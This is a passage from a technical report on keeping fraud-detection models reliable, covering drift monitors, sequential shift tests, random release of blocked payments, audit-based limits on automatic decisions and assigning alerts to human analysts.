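Solozobov tested several of these signals on 1.37 million loans made through the lending platform Lending Club from 2008 to 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which later borrowers would default. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008. They tracked score stability, feature stability, the average uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of the model's confidence.

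Solozobov then created three damaged versions of the data. The first added random noise to three features, including the borrower's income. The second added the same noise and also reversed the outcomes of some loans, so that a repaid loan was recorded as a default or vice versa. The third reversed only outcomes, starting with 3% of loans in 2009 and reaching 25% in 2013. These are the results for 2013.

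| Version of the data | Score PSI | Feature PSI | Uncertainty | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in features | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Noise and reversed outcomes | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Reversed outcomes only | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

The noise in the features changed the readings of all four monitors, but reversing the outcomes of a quarter of the loans changed none of them, in 2013 or any other year. The confidence measures were also misleading, because uncertainty fell when the noise made the features worse.

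The zeros follow from how such monitors work. Each one computes a number $T(X)$ from the case features $X$ and the scores that a fixed model derives from them. If the mix of features $P(X)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of $T(X)$, even if $P(Y\mid X)$, the chance of the outcome $Y$ (fraud) given the features, changes. Adding more monitors of this kind does not help, because they all depend on $X$ alone. The result was certain in advance, though the experiment does confirm that the software had no hidden access to the labels.

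The argument also applies to disagreement between models, which Solozobov considers the most promising way to detect fraudsters who leave the mix of features intact. If neither model has learned from data collected since the change, their disagreement also depends only on the features. It can reveal the new fraud only if one of the models has learned from more recent labels.

Real fraudsters will usually change the mix of features at least slightly, so the blind spot is less complete in practice than in the experiment. But the change can be as small as the 0.0006 in the account-opening example.

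A working team would have struggled to spot even the changes that showed up. Borrowers changed so much over the decade that the undamaged data had already set off a "critical" alarm by 2011. The effect of the noise was clear only by comparison with an undamaged copy, which no live system has. The result was cleaner on fraud data from about 590,000 online transactions over six months, when little else was changing. Solozobov's combined monitors detected every period with altered features but missed every change that affected only the outcomes.

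### Early disputes and analysts' decisions

Some signals, such as early disputes, give information about outcomes long before the labels are complete. If last week's payments drew twice as many disputes in their first seven days as payments usually do, the team has evidence that fraud is getting through, even if the mix of payments looks normal. The early count misses frauds that customers notice late, and it cannot show a rise in wrongly declined payments. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as a new button in a bank's app that makes disputes easier to file.

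*Mind the Gap* describes how a team at Meta predicted which users would fail to pay. Final outcomes took weeks or months, so the team trained models on provisional labels based on what happened soon after each transaction. These labels contain more mistakes than the final ones, but by the time the final ones arrive, behaviour may have changed. In a live test, the approach increased revenue by a statistically significant amount. The same trade-off exists in fraud, although early signs of nonpayment may be easier to find than those of a well-hidden theft.

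Analysts' decisions arrive even sooner. An analyst who calls a customer and learns that a suspicious purchase was genuine has information that the model's features did not contain. A team can track how often analysts override the model, for instance by approving payments it had flagged. A rising override rate may mean that honest customers have changed their habits, while more frequent escalations may mean that analysts are seeing a pattern they don't recognise.

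Both rates also move when the fraud rate or the analysts' accuracy changes, so a shift in either does not necessarily mean the system is getting worse. Slow drift can stay within the range a team treats as normal. Most importantly, neither rate reflects new fraud that scores below the review band, because no analyst sees it.

### Separating harmful from harmless change

If a team checks its monitors every day and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 97%. Sequential tests avoid this by limiting the total chance of a false alarm, however long they run. Several recent ones are also designed to ignore harmless changes.

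*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on conformal prediction. When the label of a new case arrives, the test calculates the share of past cases that the model fitted at least as badly. If nothing has changed, these shares, called p-values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A run of small p-values means that the model fits the new cases worse than the old ones.

The test combines this evidence as a series of bets. In a simplified version, the stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by $1.5 - p$ after each case, where $p$ is the p-value. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Fourteen p-values of 0.1 in a row would take it past 100 and raise the alarm. The full method divides the stake among several bets because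 unusually large p-values are also a sign of change.

The test gives past cases different weights so that harmless changes don't trigger it. Suppose payments from phones rise from 20% to 40% of all payments. Past phone payments then count double and the others count three-quarters as much, so the test compares the new payments with a past that has the same mix. A second test checks only the features. If it detects a change and the weighted test doesn't, the change is probably harmless. If both detect a change, the new cases are too different from past ones for reweighting to handle. If only the weighted test detects a change, the relation between features and outcomes has probably changed, which is the kind of change Solozobov's monitors missed.

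The weighted test can detect that change because it uses labels. In the experiments, each label was available as soon as its case arrived. In fraud review, the test would have to run on cases that are weeks or months old, and only on those the system had let through.

The limit on false alarms also depends on the weights being correct, so an alarm can mean that the software estimated them badly. A second condition, bag sufficiency, allows a new case to depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The paper added this condition only in its fifth version, after a counterexample was found. The experiments' results stand because the condition always holds in their setting.

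On three datasets covering medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, the weighted test took an average of 116 to 190 cases to detect a harmful change, while a comparable earlier method took 537 to 803. None of this data concerned fraud. Detecting a change in fraud would probably take far more cases, because at a 1% fraud rate, 190 payments would contain about two frauds.

Other methods avoid the wait for labels by predicting the model's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues at JPMorgan (2024) trained a second model to estimate how wrong the first would be on each case. Their test raises an alarm when the share of cases with a high estimated error grows too much. The test is designed to limit false alarms, but that limit holds only if the second model does not start flagging more cases that the first model gets right. They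 trained models to predict income in one US state, then tested the method on census data from other states and years. It caught 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

Sethi and colleagues applied a similar idea to card fraud. They trained the error predictor on data from later months than the fraud model's, so that it could learn the mistakes a model makes as it ages. The system raises an alert if, for example, the estimated number of false positives rises 25% above normal. On two of Mastercard's own datasets, it detected failing models better than statistical drift tests did. Another alert tracks the share of fraud losses that the model prevents. This one is harder to use before labels arrive, because the published formula divides by the true total of fraud, which isn't known yet.

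Two other label-free methods have weaker evidence for use in fraud. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement among possible models to ignore harmless changes, but its real-world tests used images and healthcare data, and its detection rates varied between runs. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) adapted control charts at American Express. A control chart is a factory quality-control tool that raises an alarm when a number leaves its normal range. The researchers tested their method only in simulations.

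All the error predictors work from features, so they can detect a rise in familiar kinds of mistake, such as when more customers come from a group on which the model has always performed poorly. Like simpler monitors, they miss new fraud that looks like an ordinary payment, because it will get a low estimated error. A team can use this early warning, which can miss the most dangerous change, wait for a later one based on labels, or use both.

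### Learning from analysts and from late labels

Analysts' findings are recent and concern real outcomes, so they are valuable for both monitoring and updating the model, but there are very few of them. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) describes a card system that raised 100 alerts a day, or about 3,000 a month. If the company handles 100,000 payments a day, a month of older payments supplies 3 million labels. If both were combined in a single training set, the analysts' findings would have little effect on the model.

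Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained two models, one on recent findings from analysts and one on older payments whose labels had had time to arrive. The fraud score combines them:

$$P(\text{fraud}) = w\,P_{\text{delayed}} + (1-w)\,P_{\text{feedback}},$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the model trained on older payments gives an order a 10% probability of fraud, the one trained on analysts' findings gives it 60%, and the weights are equal, the combined score is 35%. The order can then reach an analyst weeks before its pattern appears in the older data. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested the approach on more than 75 million online card payments made over three years and found it particularly effective.

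A widening gap between the two models can also be a sign of drift. Unlike disagreement between two old models, this gap reflects recent outcomes. Analysts mostly check risky payments, so the model trained on their findings learns from data with far more fraud than usual. The two models will therefore never agree completely, and a team should look for a change in the gap rather than a particular size.

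That selection also limits what the newer model can learn. Analysts' findings cover recent payments on the cards they check but include little about cards that never raised an alert. Carcillo and colleagues cite research showing that drift can go unnoticed among cases very different from those people label, and that random selection is better at finding it. But they argue that no working fraud system could choose all its checks at random, because only about 0.2% of the payments in their data were fraudulent and analysts would find almost no fraud. They propose using most of the day's 100 alerts for the highest scores and reserving a few for exploration, which can include random checks of payments that the model rates as low risk.

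## How much human checking justifies automatic decisions?

Random checks can reveal fraud that the scores miss. The number of checks a team needs to justify continuing to approve or block payments automatically depends mainly on how much error the organisation will tolerate and how quickly fraud might be changing.

Ordinary records don't settle the question because they lack outcomes for some cases, a problem called selective labels. When a payment is blocked, nobody learns whether the customer was honest, and nobody investigates a case that the system didn't flag. Unknown outcomes can outnumber known ones. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eBay payments from February 2026. Their data included about 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones whose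 outcomes will never be known.

Tests of new systems can have the same gap. *SR-Fraud* (2026) evaluated a language-model system on 16,140 payments that earlier checks had allowed, so the results don't cover payments those checks stop.

A team that counts every blocked case as fraud can underestimate its false positive rate. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* examined this in experiments on account opening, where some applicants labelled as fraudulent were honest. A bank relying on those labels would have believed its false positive rate was 5% when the true rate was much higher.

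Leitão and colleagues point out that a team can still compare decision-makers by how much they block and how much fraud they let through. If two models each block 3% of similar payments, the one that lets through less fraud is better at that blocking rate. This comparison ranks the models but doesn't show how many honest customers either one turns away.

### Letting some blocked payments through

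*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, describes how the payment company Stripe dealt with the problem. After a fraud model had been running for a year, a replacement trained in the same way performed much worse. Manapat doubts that fraudsters had adapted enough to explain the decline. The old model had blocked much of the fraud that the new one needed to learn from.

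The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked and wait for disputes. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented figures for a million payments. The model approves 900,000, of which 10,000 turn out to be fraudulent. It would block the other 100,000, but the company releases 5,000 of them at random, and 4,000 of those are fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Precision is about 80%, and recall is about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the releases, the company would know about the 10,000 frauds it missed, but not that about a fifth of the payments it blocked were legitimate. The company also gives each released payment a weight of 20 when it trains the next model, because the other 19 have no known outcome.

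*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a similar practice, always approving a certain share of payments as a control group, and warns that the resulting fraud makes it expensive. At the error costs of the merchant discussed earlier ($300 for approving a fraudulent $100 order and $80 for declining an honest one), the 5,000 releases would lose $1.2 million to fraud, save $80,000 on honest orders, and measure precision to within about one percentage point. Manapat suggests a fixed budget for such losses, for example $10,000 a month. That would pay for about 45 releases, enough to measure precision only to within about 12 points.

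Under the usual dispute rules, the merchant bears the loss when a fraudulent transaction is released, even if the payment processor runs the test. A processor should therefore agree with its merchants beforehand on who will pay.

A company can get more from its budget by releasing more payments near the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. If payment $i$ had a probability $p_i$ of release, it then counts as $1/p_i$ payments. With $y_i = 1$ for fraud and $0$ otherwise, the estimate from the released payments is

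$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{\sum_i y_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}.$$

Suppose the company releases a fraud that had a 20% chance of release and an honest payment that had a 25% chance. The fraud counts as five payments and the honest payment counts as four, so estimated precision is 5/9, or 56%. The company can use the same releases to test any number of new models and cut-offs.

Very small release probabilities make estimates of precision and recall unstable. If a company releases one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each released payment counts as 10,000 in the estimates. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90 days jumped around as such payments entered and left the window.

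The method also assumes the cases are independent, but a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row. If the company decided each attempt separately at a 5% release rate, at least one would get through 40% of the time. Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole session.

*Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared this kind of weighting with live experiments at another payment company, where the aim was to get more payments authorised, not to catch fraud. The weighted estimates correlated with the live results at above 0.8 every week, while estimates from a model that predicted the outcomes correlated negatively. It took about a million payments for most of the random variation in the weighted estimates to disappear.

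Product or regulatory constraints often prevent companies from releasing blocked payments at random, according to *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta. Tocker instead estimates the share of fraud among blocked payments from approved payments with similar predicted risk. In tests on public card data with mock blocking rules, the best version was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. On simulated data that did not fit its assumptions, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure only 76% of the time. The method also needs approved payments that resemble the blocked ones, and there are none if a rule blocks every payment of a certain kind.

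Qu and colleagues used blocked payments to help train their system. A language model wrote the rule for rewarding the system, and for blocked payments this rule relied mainly on the score from eBay's newest fraud model. When their system and the existing one each caught 80% of fraud by value on later payments, theirs had a precision of 55% by value, compared with 47% for the existing one. Training on blocked payments may be useful, but it can't replace random releases as a check. If the newest model is wrong about a group of blocked customers, checking against its scores won't expose the mistake. Qu and colleagues also warn against treating the rewards as true labels.

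### Testing below the alert threshold

In money-laundering monitoring, no customer disputes a missed case, so banks have to look for missed cases themselves. In below-threshold testing, investigators review a sample of cases that fell just short of raising an alert. If many turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high. Hong Kong's banking regulator, HKMA (2023), lists testing both above and below the threshold as good practice for adjusting it.

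FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes a bank that ran these tests and disregarded the results. U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its software produced each month, so a high-risk account could go unexamined because other accounts scored higher. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in below-threshold tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. That year it had 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets.

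A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had failed to report over $318 million in suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. The bank filed 1,528 reports late. The penalty, which also covered other failings, was $185 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018). But expectations about testing may change. In the fact sheet for a rule proposed in April 2026, FinCEN (2026) shares the industry's concerns about applying the banking supervisors' principles for managing model risk to anti-money-laundering programmes.

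The 50% figure applies only to transactions just below the alert limits. To find crime that scores far lower, investigators need to check a random sample of everything the system lets through. These checks, called diagnostic audits, take analysts' time and may delay honest customers, but unlike releasing blocked payments, they don't let more fraud through. Most find nothing because fraud is rare, but enough clean audits are evidence that the system's approvals are safe.

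### How many clean audits are enough?

Suppose a company accepts that up to 2% of its automatic approvals may be fraudulent. If the true share were exactly 2%, the chance of finding no fraud in $n$ random audits would be $0.98^n$, which falls below 5% at 149 audits. If the company audits 149 random approvals and finds no fraud, it can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 2%.

The audits describe past payments, so the company may want to reserve part of the limit for drift since then. If $\alpha$ is the limit and $\rho$ the part reserved for drift, the minimum number of clean audits is

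$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\bigl(1-(\alpha-\rho)\bigr)},$$

rounded up.

| Limit on fraud among approvals | Reserved for drift | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 149 |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 299 |
| 0.1% | None | 2,995 |

A company should plan for more than 149 audits. If 1% of its approvals are fraudulent, it is within the 2% limit, but there is only a 22% chance that 149 audits would find no fraud. If the audits found one fraud, the company would need 285 audits in total to reach the same conclusion under the formula that Deng uses.

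### Automating only what the audits support

In Deng's framework, people decide every case unless recent random audits justify an automatic decision. It works as follows:

1. The organisation sets a limit on each kind of error, such as 2% fraud among automatic approvals and 5% honest payments among automatic blocks. It also states how fast it thinks these error rates could rise.
2. The system selects a fixed share of cases for audit at random, including cases it would decide automatically.
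3. For each possible cut-off, it uses the audits whose results have arrived to calculate an upper bound on the error rate. It then adds an allowance for the age of the evidence.
4. It automatically approves cases up to the highest cut-off that stays within the limit, and automatically blocks cases above the lowest one that does. People decide the rest.

The allowance is necessary because Deng's proof that past records cannot establish today's error rate also applies to random audits, which cover earlier payments. The organisation therefore has to assume some limit on how fast conditions change.

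If $U$ is the upper bound from the audits, $L$ the fastest expected rise per day and $\bar g$ the average age of the results in days, an automatic action is allowed only if

$$U + L\bar g \le \alpha.$$

Suppose the limit is 2% and the company thinks the share of fraud could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. It combines 30 days of audits, and each result takes three days to arrive. The average result is 17.5 days old, so the company allows for a rise of 0.35 points and needs at least 181 clean audits. If it waits 60 days for customer disputes instead, the average age is 74.5 days, the allowance is 1.49 points, and it needs at least 586. If fraud could rise by 0.03 points a day, the allowance for the 60-day results would exceed the whole limit, and no number of audits would be enough.

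### One day's decision

Deng tested the framework on IEEE-CIS, a public set of about 590,000 online payments, and published one day's record. The completed audits covered 6,643 payments with scores low enough for automatic approval, of which 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, which was within the 2% limit with no allowance for drift.

The company in this simulation could therefore approve low-scoring payments automatically, but no cut-off qualified for automatic blocking. Of the day's 3,267 payments, the system approved 2,777 and sent 490 to people. People also audited 308 of the automatic approvals, for a total of 798 reviews (24.4% of all payments). Of the 2,777 approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

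The upper bound is well above 1.28% partly because the system tests up to 40 cut-offs for each action and repeats those tests daily. To keep the overall chance of any unsafe authorisation at 5%, it has to apply a much stricter standard to each test. A single test at 95% confidence would have given an upper bound of about 1.65%. The stricter standard also raises the minimum number of clean audits from 149 to 390.

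The decision also depended on making no allowance for drift. The audit results were 15 days old on average. If the company had allowed for a rise of just 0.1 percentage points over that time, this cut-off would have failed.

### How often to audit

Each audit adds to the evidence for automatic decisions but takes analysts' time, which automation is supposed to save. Deng compared four audit rates on the IEEE-CIS data, with results arriving after three days. The table gives the total share of payments that people reviewed. The other two columns are approximations calculated from these totals.

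| Audit rate | Total reviewed | Decided by people | Audits of automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

At a 5% audit rate, the audits provide too little evidence, so people have to decide more cases. Raising the rate to 10% reduces the total time people spend on audits and decisions, but raising it further increases that time.

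The best rate depends on the data. With no label delay, a rate of 20% required the least work on two other datasets, one of European card payments and one of bitcoin transactions. The review load also varies over time. In the main tests, people reviewed an average of 24.1% of the IEEE-CIS payments, but more than 30% on nearly one day in eleven. On the European card data, where the limit on fraud was only 0.1%, they reviewed an average of 46.0%, and in some hours they had to review every payment.

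The quality of the fraud model also matters. When Deng replaced the original model with a simpler one, the share of IEEE-CIS payments that the system could decide automatically fell from 84.4% to 35.6%.

### The effects of drift and delay

The 84.4% figure assumes no drift. If the company allows for a rise in fraud of 0.02 percentage points a day, the share the system can decide automatically falls to 53.0%. At 0.05 points a day the share is 5.4%, and at 0.1 points it is zero.

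The amount of automation therefore depends heavily on an assumption about how much the error rate could rise from one period to the next, which is difficult to check. Deng tried to estimate a reasonable allowance for this drift from earlier audits, but there were too few of them, and the typical estimates were about 8 to 16 times the entire error limit. In a simulation where the true error rate was just above the limit, a company that allowed for half the actual drift authorised the unsafe action up to 61% of the time, compared with 4% when its allowance was correct. Allowing for too much drift was safer but blocked most of the automation that would have been justified.

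When labels arrive late, the evidence is older and there is less of it. On the European card data with a 10% audit rate, the audits supported an automatic action 25.4% of the time when results were immediate and only 2.9% of the time when they took seven hours. Card disputes can take months, so a company using this framework needs analysts who can reach reliable conclusions much sooner.

### When the limit is too loose

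Deng also tested the framework on the artificial bank account applications, with a 2% limit on fraud among approvals and audit results that took a month. The test plan predicted that all decisions would return to people when the drift allowance reached 10% of the error limit per month. Instead, about 99% of decisions stayed automatic in every run, so the framework failed.

An allowance of 10% used up only 0.2 points of the 2% limit. Deng concludes that no single allowance can serve as a general signal to stop automation. The limit was also very loose for this data. Only about 1.3% of the applications in the test months were fraudulent, so a bank that approved every application would have met the limit without catching any fraud.

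The same problem affects the IEEE-CIS results to a lesser degree. About 3.7% of those payments were fraudulent, and the automatic approvals stayed within the 2% limit while containing roughly a third of all the fraud. A company should therefore also set a target for recall, which it can estimate from the same audits. It may also need a limit on the value of fraud, because in the European card data, fraud's share of the money approved automatically was about three times its share of the number of payments approved.

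Deng's framework did not consistently reduce human review compared with simpler methods. On the IEEE-CIS data, people reviewed 24.1% of payments under the framework, 26.3% with cut-offs fixed from earlier audits, and 23.2% with a method that used current audits without an allowance. On the card and bitcoin data, both simpler methods needed less review than the framework. Its main advantage is that the organisation has to state how much drift it is willing to assume and can see which automatic decisions depend on that assumption.

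None of the datasets contained real audits. Deng simulated them by revealing the recorded outcomes of randomly chosen cases after a delay, which assumes that auditors are always right. If auditors had missed even one fraud in twenty, the upper bound on the true share of fraud would have been 2.006% instead of 1.906%, and the system could not have used the cut-off it did.

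## Which cases should go to a person, and to which person?

Random audits can show how many decisions a system may safely make alone, but not whether a person would do better on the rest. A review takes an analyst's time, and the analyst may also get the case wrong, so review is worthwhile only if it prevents enough costly mistakes.

### The review band

Organisations usually set the review band with a method based on Chow's 1970 work on letting a classifier leave cases undecided. They compare the expected cost of each option and choose the one with the lowest.

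Suppose a missed fraud costs $200, wrongly blocking a customer costs $40 and a review costs $5. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, approving a payment costs $200p$ on average and blocking it costs $40(1-p)$. Without analysts, the merchant should block payments above a probability of 16.7%, where the two costs are equal. With an analyst who is always right, the merchant should send payments between 2.5% and 87.5% to review, because approving is cheaper below that range and blocking is cheaper above it.

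Now suppose the analyst wrongly approves 20% of frauds and wrongly blocks 20% of honest customers. The expected cost of a review becomes

$$5 + 0.2\times 200p + 0.2\times 40(1-p) = 13 + 32p.$$

The band shrinks to probabilities between about 7.7% and 37.5%. The table shows the expected cost of each option in dollars.

| Probability of fraud | Approve | Block | Perfect analyst | Analyst who errs 20% of the time |
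|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0 | 39.2 | 5.0 | 13.6 |
| 10% | 20.0 | 36.0 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 50% | 100.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 29.0 |
| 90% | 180.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 41.8 |

The model's uncertainty alone does not justify escalation. Review is the cheapest option when the probability of fraud is 10%, even though the model is fairly confident that the payment is genuine. At 50%, where the model is least certain, blocking the payment is cheaper than sending it to the fallible analyst. If the analyst's error rate rose above 42.5%, review would not be the cheapest option at any probability.

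The band also depends on whose costs the organisation counts. If wrongly blocking someone costs $120 instead of $40, perhaps because the person loses access to a bank account, the band for the fallible analyst becomes 15.8% to 66.9%. All these cut-offs depend on the probabilities being well calibrated.

Some cases are easier for people than others, so using a single error rate for the analyst is a simplification. Take two payments that the model gives the same 30% probability of fraud, at the original costs. Approving either would cost $60 on average, and blocking it would cost $28. For the first, the analyst can call the customer and is wrong only 5% of the time, so a review costs $9.40. For the second, the thief may have taken over the customer's phone, and the analyst is wrong 45% of the time. A review then costs $44.60, so the merchant should block the payment.

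### Learning to defer

In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced learning to defer, a way of training a system to take such differences into account. They argued that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases that are hardest for the model, so an analyst's time may be better spent on cases where the model is more confident but the analyst is more often right.

Leitão and colleagues set out the original method, which trains two neural networks together. One predicts the outcome and the other decides whether to hand the case to a person. For case $i$, let $y_i$ be the true outcome, $m_i$ the model's prediction and $h_i$ the person's decision. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers to the person and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises

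$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell(y_i,m_i) + s_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i\neq y_i] + s_i\gamma\Bigr].$$

If the model decides, the penalty is $\ell$, which grows as the model gives less probability to the true outcome. If the analyst decides, the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision, plus a fixed amount $\gamma$ for the analyst's time. Suppose the model gives a fraudulent payment a 30% probability of fraud. The model's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.3, or about 1.20. If the analyst recognised the fraud and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the penalty for deferring is only 0.1, so training makes the system more likely to defer similar payments.

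During training, $s_i$ is a probability rather than a firm choice. If the system defers a type of payment 95% of the time, the model's mistakes on that type count for only 5% of their usual weight. Training can therefore focus on the cases the model will decide. This may help a small model a lot, because less of its limited capacity goes to cases that people will handle.

Leitão and colleagues point out two drawbacks of joint training for fraud teams. If analysts become unavailable, the model has to decide cases that it was trained to ignore. Its scores are also a poor guide for analysts. Analysts at the merchant described earlier see the fraud score when they review a payment, but a jointly trained model's score would be least reliable on the payments they receive.

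Joint training can damage the model in other ways. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) compared methods that treat deferral to each expert as an extra answer a classifier can give. In one test on forest data, with five other models as the experts, every standard method of this kind made the classifier worse, and one method deferred every case.

The alternative is to train the fraud model on all cases first and then learn who should decide each one. This makes the model somewhat less specialised, but it can still advise analysts and decide cases when they are unavailable. It is probably the better choice for a team whose staffing changes from day to day.

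### Most alerts have only one analyst's decision

The original method needs a human decision on every training case. Extending it to a team usually requires a decision from every analyst on every case, or 90,000 decisions for nine analysts and 10,000 alerts. Fraud teams rarely have such records, because having all nine analysts review every alert would cut the number of alerts the team could review to a ninth.

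Using a model to guess what analysts would have decided on cases they didn't review is risky. Leitão and colleagues note that analysts don't review random cases, so a model of their behaviour learned from doubtful payments may not apply to ordinary ones.

Newer methods need fewer expert decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes consulting only some of the experts during training. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction instead of training a deferral model. On a set of medical images, it used 10.5% of the expert labels. With two of the three image networks tested, it beat every learning-to-defer method in the comparison, and with the third it came second. Neither result concerns fraud.

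Even one decision per alert is of limited use if nobody knows whether it was right. Leitão and colleagues therefore consider learning to defer unable to deal with selective labels, where the correct answer is known only for some cases, depending on the decision made. One proposed alternative learns from financial results, counting a declined purchase as zero and an approved one as revenue or a loss. A merchant can observe these results but still has to decide how to account for lost customers. The method also needs a human decision on every training case.

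### Assigning alerts to a team

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, present a method called DeCCaF that can learn from one analyst's decision per alert. It has three parts:

1. A fraud model estimates the probability that an alert is fraudulent. If this is 30%, an automatic rejection has a 30% chance of being right and an automatic acceptance has a 70% chance.
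2. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to decide the alert correctly. It learns from the alert's features, the analyst's identity and whether the analyst's past decisions were right. One model covers the whole team, so it can use what colleagues have in common when an individual has few recorded decisions.
3. An optimisation program assigns a batch of alerts, such as a day's work, without exceeding anyone's review capacity.

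The batch matters because giving each alert to the person best at it may not give the best results overall. Suppose Rosa and Tom each have time for one more alert. These are their chances of deciding each alert correctly.

| | Rosa | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Alert 2 | 90% | 60% |

Rosa is more likely than Tom to decide either alert correctly, by five percentage points on Alert 1 and 30 points on Alert 2. If the system takes the alerts in order, it gives Rosa the first and Tom the second, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two raises the expected number to 1.80, because Rosa's advantage is larger on Alert 2.

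For a whole batch, let $A_{i,a}$ be 1 if alert $i$ goes to decision-maker $a$ and 0 otherwise. The aim is

$$\max_A \sum_i\sum_a \hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a},$$

where $x_i$ stands for the alert's features and $\hat P$ is the estimated probability of a correct decision. Each alert must go to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst must receive the number of alerts set for that batch. The organisation can also treat that number as a maximum. It sets capacities when it assigns the work, so it doesn't have to retrain the models when someone is on holiday.

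The published formula has "arg min" where this one has a maximum. Taken literally, the published version would send alerts to the decision-makers most likely to get them wrong. The "arg min" is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes maximising correctness and Pearson later printed the same objective with "argmax". Finding the exact solution can take a long time for a large batch, so Alves and colleagues stop the program early. On their machine, running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

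Fraud teams also have to allow for the different costs of false positives and false negatives. DeCCaF does this by giving costly cases more weight when it trains both models. Alves and colleagues inferred the costs from the cut-off that raised the alerts. If it is best to flag applications above a probability $t$, a false positive costs $t/(1-t)$ times as much as a false negative. They give this ratio as 0.057, so one missed fraud costs as much as about 17.5 wrongly rejected applicants. Their published cut-off of 0.051 gives 0.054 instead. They also tested ratios five times higher and five times lower.

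Weighting the training data is enough to choose the best decision-maker for a single alert, but not for a batch. If a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, an alert with a 50% probability of fraud has about 3.5 times as much at stake as one with a 10% probability. The formula adds up the weighted probabilities without accounting for this difference, so it may assign the best analyst to alerts where little can be lost. Multiplying each term by the expected cost at stake would fix the problem.

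Working in batches also assumes that cases can wait. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeCCaF and similar methods have no deadline for a decision. Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, lets a bank hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a payment that nobody reviews in time goes through and cannot be reversed, so sending a payment to an analyst who is too busy to review it in time amounts to approving it.

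### How well the assignment worked

Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on alerts from the artificial bank account applications discussed earlier. The nine analysts were also artificial. For each one, the researchers wrote a formula that set the chance of a mistake based on the application's features and the fraud score, then used it to generate decisions. The training data contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst, with alerts assigned at random.

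In the basic test, the fraud model and every analyst each had to decide a tenth of the alerts. Four other versions varied these shares somewhat. The table gives the average penalty for mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The older method also estimates each analyst's accuracy, but it uses a separate model for each person and assigns alerts one at a time.

| False positive rate of the alert model | Cost of a false positive | Reject all | Fraud model alone | Random assignment | Older method | DeCCaF |
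|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%. They don't specify the comparison, but the rounded figures in the table give about 9% against the older method and 13% against random assignment. DeCCaF did significantly better than both in five of the six settings. In the first row, it beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 runs, which could easily be chance.

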